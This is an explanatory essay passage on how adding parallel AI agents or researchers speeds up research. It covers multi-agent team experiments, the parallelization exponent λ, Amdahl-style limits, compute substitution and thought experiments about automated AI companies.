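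As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment with NanoGPT. The closest test is *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which ran up to 100 agents on each of 12 tasks, usually for 12 hours, using Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. Some agents worked alone and others worked in teams. Each team shared a forum but had no manager, and the teams didn't communicate with one another. A program scored every submission, and only the best one counted.

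| Task | Best of 10 separate agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying items in a network (points) | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Filling gaps in a Lean proof (points) | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid (points) | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Speeding up a model's text generation (tokens per millisecond) | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

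Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. One of the largest gains was on the Lean task, probably because it consists of many missing proofs and team members can combine the ones they find. Sharing didn't help with text generation, where most attempts failed completely and left little to share.

Wang and colleagues explain the results with the same arithmetic that applies to picking the best of many ideas. The best of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above. On the network task, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The lone agents' lower average outweighs the advantage of having ten times as many tries.

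Wang and colleagues tried a team of 100 agents on four tasks, where it scored lower than a team of 64. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Agents in a team tend to copy its best solution, which helps a small team but can leave a large one with a single approach. The evidence is limited because each of these large teams ran only once or twice, and its forum index listed only the newest and unread posts.

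On three tasks, teams in which one agent assigned all the work also did worse than agents working separately, because the other agents had to wait for instructions. Kim and colleagues had found that a coordinator helped with financial analysis, but such analysis divides naturally into different parts.

### Scores, time and equipment

One agent could make the 100 separate attempts one after another and expect the same best score, but it would need 50 days instead of 12 hours. The 100 agents are therefore 100 times as fast at reaching that score, even though the last 50 add little to it.

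Comparing times also accounts for the fact that early gains are easier. In the NanoGPT runs, Fable 5 took one day to make its first 280 steps of improvement and nearly eight more to make the next 284. A group of agents that made both improvements in one day would have made only twice as much progress as the single agent did in its first day, but it would have worked 8.7 times as fast. An experiment of the kind Trammell proposes could therefore report both how far each group gets and how long one agent takes to match that result.

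In these tests, more agents usually meant more equipment. On the tasks that involved programming AI chips, Wang and colleagues gave every agent its own H100 chip for testing, so a team of 100 needed 100 chips, plus another 40 to run the language model. *ENPIRE* (2026) reports that adding agents greatly shortened the search for a good way to control a robot, but each extra agent came with its own robot.

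An AI company might add agents much faster than it adds chips. If an experiment takes half an hour on one chip, ten agents with a chip each can run 240 experiments in 12 hours, while ten agents sharing one chip can run only 24. A clearer test would vary the number of agents and the number of chips separately.

### Open-ended questions

Much research can't be scored automatically. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling a language model's personality, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on language models, plus computing for experiments, and could delegate work to other agents. The researchers who wrote the two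 papers then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering, including literature searches, debugging and hundreds of experiments. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew that AI had written the papers, which may have influenced them, but they found serious problems, such as broad conclusions based on a few failed tests. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes on one of the questions.

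Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both left more than half of their language-model budgets unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have helped.

Kirgis and colleagues didn't test large groups of agents on these questions. If a hundred agents all abandoned the hardest idea after a few small tests, most would probably write similar papers. If a few persisted and succeeded, someone would still have to find their papers among the rest, and a thorough review took an expert days. AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the original authors and never accepted either agent's final paper. But both papers were poor, so this doesn't show whether AI reviewers would recognize a good one.

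## How much extra parallel researchers add to progress

Adding researchers to a whole field differs from adding them to one problem, because people who aren't useful on one question can move to another. Economists summarize the overall effect with a single exponent, usually written λ. If the number of researchers grows n-fold, research effort grows by a factor of n^λ.

When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When λ is below 1, each researcher contributes less as more of them work at the same time, an effect called the parallelization penalty. At λ = 0.4, for example, 50 times as many researchers produce only about 4.8 times the effective effort.

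| Researchers | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 50 times | 3.2 | 4.8 | 18.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 7.9 | 15.8 | 178 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 63 | 251 | 31,623 | 1,000,000 |

### Duplicated effort or harder ideas

The exponent comes from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. An earlier model had made economic growth proportional to the amount of research. As *second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains, Jones pointed out that the number of researchers had risen enormously over the past century but growth hadn't sped up. In his model,

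growth rate of technology = constant × R^λ / A^β,

where R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

Both parts of the formula can explain why more researchers haven't brought faster growth. Either they get in each other's way or the remaining ideas are harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of research effort from 1930 to 2015 at about 4% a year, and the growth of technology in the economy as a whole at 1.25%. For technology to keep growing steadily at these rates, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so 4λ must equal 1.25β. Many pairs of values satisfy this:

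| λ | β that fits the same history | Immediate effect of 50 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | Growth 50 times as fast |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 18.8 times |
| 0.4 | 1.28 | 4.8 times |

The three rows fit 85 years of data equally well, but their predictions for a sudden jump in the number of researchers differ by a factor of ten. To tell them apart, economists would need cases where the number of researchers changed sharply while technology stayed about the same, but the two have usually grown together.

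AI companies' data have the same problem, since their staff numbers have grown rapidly while their algorithms have improved. Tadepalli therefore estimates only a ratio that combines λ and β. He finds that each doubling of cumulative research has come with 1.07 doublings in the efficiency of AI systems, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In the simplest models, a ratio above 1 means that fully automated research would keep accelerating on fixed hardware. The size of the first jump can't be worked out from this ratio. At any given ratio above 1, a lower λ also makes the later acceleration slower.

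In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) combine a similar ratio with direct evidence of how much AI helps researchers. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think it has been rising.

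### The values forecasters assume

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 online post, discusses lower values. In the comments, its author says 0.4 is about the harshest penalty they have heard of and believes it comes from software engineering studies, but doesn't name any. Neither figure comes from an experiment that varied the number of researchers working on AI.

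Other forecasts report some results without a value for the parallel labour penalty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes λ and β separately but discusses returns to research in terms of their ratio. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes a graph of possible AI progress that leaves out the penalty. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) treats diminishing returns to parallel labour as a separate parameter.

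A single value of λ may also be wrong for any large change in the number of researchers. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem takes at least 10 hours, plus an average of 90 more hours to succeed. Going from one worker to ten then has the same effect as λ = 0.72, going from ten to 100 as λ = 0.24, and going from 100 to 1,000 as λ = 0.03. A field offers more to do than one problem, so its λ should fall more slowly. One reason it might fall, suggested in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is that a growing population of AI researchers could take on the most parallelizable tasks first, leaving later arrivals with tasks that are harder to split.

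### A limit on useful researchers

If λ stays constant at any value above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Even at λ = 0.4, a billion times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast and finish a year's work in just over two hours. Trammell objects that today's tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once, as in his robot factory example.

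Amdahl's law gives a simple version of such a limit. Suppose extra workers can't shorten 20% of a project's time but can divide the other 80% perfectly. The speed-up with n workers is then 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/n), which never reaches five. The last column below also applies a parallelization penalty of λ = 0.4 to the other 80%.

| Workers | λ = 0.4, no fixed part | 20% fixed, rest splits perfectly | 20% fixed, λ = 0.4 for the rest |
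|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 251 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

A model with a constant exponent and a model in which a fixed 20% of the work can't be done in parallel give almost the same estimate for 50 workers, but their estimates differ 50-fold for a million. Data from modest increases in the number of researchers may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a company can run millions of AI researchers.

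The same arithmetic applies when AI speeds up only some kinds of work. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, calculates that doing 40% of scientific work 90 times as fast would make scientific work overall only about 1.65 times as fast. Jones and Tonetti find a similar effect in a model of the whole economy, where the tasks that people still do hold back growth even after machines have taken over most other tasks.

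Better tools can bring the fixed part below 20% by shortening it or letting people split it. Trammell treats these tools, which he calls "parallelization technology", as a separate input to research. Effective research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools to coordinate them. For example, if a company goes from 4,000 researchers to 200,000 but its tools can coordinate only 20,000, it gets the benefit of five times as many researchers instead of 50.

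Trammell thinks that these tools have usually improved fast enough in the past that progress was limited more by a shortage of researchers than by the tools. If he is right, we can learn little from historical growth rates about what happens when researchers become abundant and the tools don't keep up.

### Three ways automated research could go

A toy model in Forethought's report shows how automated research could accelerate. Better software doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed amount of hardware can run, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. If the first doubling takes two months, the second takes 1.5 months, because twice as many researchers are doing 1.5 times as much work.

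Trammell's argument adds a condition, that tools must let the extra researchers work together. Suppose the tools are just good enough for the original workforce. The outcome then depends on how much they improve with each doubling of software:

| Growth in the number of researchers the tools can use, per doubling | First three doublings (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress accelerates as in the usual models |
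| 1.75 times | 2, 1.7, 1.5 | Progress accelerates, but more slowly |
| 1.5 times | 2, 2, 2 | Progress is exponential, with no acceleration |

These correspond to the three cases Trammell describes. In the first, which the usual models assume, the number of useful researchers grows as fast as the hardware allows. In the second, the tools improve more slowly than that but still outpace the growing difficulty of research, so an explosion happens later. In this example, the doublings would become infinitely fast after 14 months instead of eight, if no physical limit stopped them first. In the third, the tools only keep up with that difficulty, so automation may raise the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising.

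Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies to AI. He agrees that if algorithms have historically improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, software progress won't explode on fixed inputs. But if algorithms have improved faster, forecasters still need to know how quickly investment in parallelization technology produces gains. His proposed experiment with growing populations of agents would help measure this.

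### Serial experiments and coordination

Trammell identifies two bottlenecks for AI research. The first is the number of steps in an experiment that must run one after another, which more hardware doesn't reduce. The second is that a gain from one model can't speed up research until the company has built it into the next model.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how the delay in turning research gains into better models limits progress. If each gain in AI's research ability eventually leads to another 1.5 times as large, and each improvement takes six months to produce a better model, the effect of the original gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much research the company does in between. With a three-month cycle, it could grow about fivefold. Burtsev adds that limits on parallel work and coordination could slow progress before this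 delay does.

The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers have to plan work that doesn't duplicate each other's, spread out across promising directions, learn from the results and combine what they find. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement when AI researchers replace human ones, because AI copies are easier to coordinate. After that, improving coordination further would again require research, which the same bottlenecks could slow down.

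### Three imaginary companies

The slow-corporations post uses a thought experiment to argue that automated research would still go much faster. All three companies have the same total computing, equivalent to running ten million H100 chips for a year:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
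| Their quality | Like the median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has expanded quickly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. The author guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of the time. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big an improvement as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and the author's best guess is 20 times.

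Anyone who expects SlowCorp to achieve very little, but AutomatedCorp to be barely faster than NormalCorp, has to explain why extra speed and skill would stop helping at about the level of today's human researchers. In the author's thought experiment, aliens as slow and unskilled as SlowCorp's staff who doubted that faster researchers would help much would be wrong about human researchers.

The argument depends more on the researchers' speed than on their number. To allow for the parallelization penalty, the author assumes λ is roughly 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp but only 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. The fivefold and 50-fold increases in staff therefore each multiply effort by only about three. Combining the second increase with the 50-fold gain in speed gives about 160 times as much labour, before counting the researchers' higher quality. The guess of 20 times therefore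 already allows for a large loss elsewhere, most obviously because AutomatedCorp has no more computing power than NormalCorp.

### What the thought experiment leaves open

One commenter expects a speed-up closer to 10 times than 20 times. The commenter argues that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each, and that the difficulty of managing the groups could grow faster than their number. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip research, also warns that parallel projects may rediscover the same innovations. But it notes that even groups optimizing the same type of program may use different strategies and prompts, so combining their work could still be useful.

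The thought experiment assumes that AI researchers no longer lack diversity. Trammell considers their shared biases a severe limitation today, but thinks AI systems will eventually be easier to vary than human brains, for instance through further training. He also expects AI researchers may develop better judgement much faster than people do, and won't leave a company to start a competitor. These advantages could speed up research even if adding copies did little.

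Another commenter questions the comparison with SlowCorp. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher, which today's methods aren't designed for, and its researchers couldn't complete a normal large training run in a week. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have developed more parallel training methods and automated more of its experiments. SlowCorp's poor performance therefore comes partly from the sudden change, and doesn't show how much a company would gain from faster staff. The commenter didn't make a new estimate, because they found it too hard to imagine how an industry with SlowCorp's constraints would have developed.

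People also disagree about how to settle the question. One reader suggests modelling research as a dependency graph, because people who expect a small speed-up seem to picture a deep, narrow graph, while those who expect a large speed-up picture a wide one with ways around slow tasks. The post's author doubts that such models would add much to what we can learn by observing how parallel AI research is now. But current practice may not show where a limit lies for 50 times as many researchers, and nobody has a complete graph of future research.

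### Whether researchers can replace computing power

NormalCorp has 2,500 chips per researcher, while AutomatedCorp has one. AI researchers may need less computing for each useful result if they can choose much better experiments. But if every good idea needs its own compute-heavy test, most of the extra researchers will be waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute staff for computing and vice versa. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies' mix of the two changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A large change suggests that substitution is easy.

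The elasticity of substitution measures how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. It is the percentage change in the ratio of computing to researchers when their relative price changes by 1%. Whitfill and Wu's basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that the two are good substitutes. Their other model measures computing by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each calculation became cheaper. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

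Suppose computing and researchers start out equally important, and a company gets 50 times as many researchers but no more computing. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, research effort rises about 19-fold before any parallelization penalty. With an elasticity of 0.5, it less than doubles, and even an infinite number of researchers would only double it. With an elasticity of zero, it doesn't rise at all.

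The data don't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and little information about how much computing went to research. They assumed that research always used a third as much computing as training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio changed over time, their estimate for large experiments could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. Whitfill agreed in an online discussion that the elasticity might change as the industry grows and AI replaces human labour.

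Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's, because good ideas are already plentiful and the company would do better to spend its limited computing on testing them. This conclusion is too strong if AI researchers can also save computing by finding bugs early or making experiments more efficient.

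Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms could let a company run more experiments on the same chips. But if it also uses them to train larger models, it may not be able to run any more experiments near the size of those models. A reply to the slow-corporations post suggests aiming for smaller models. It estimates that using about a thousandth of the computing for the largest training run would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if research then went much faster. The other participant in the discussion found the strategy plausible, but doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models using only models the size of GPT-2.
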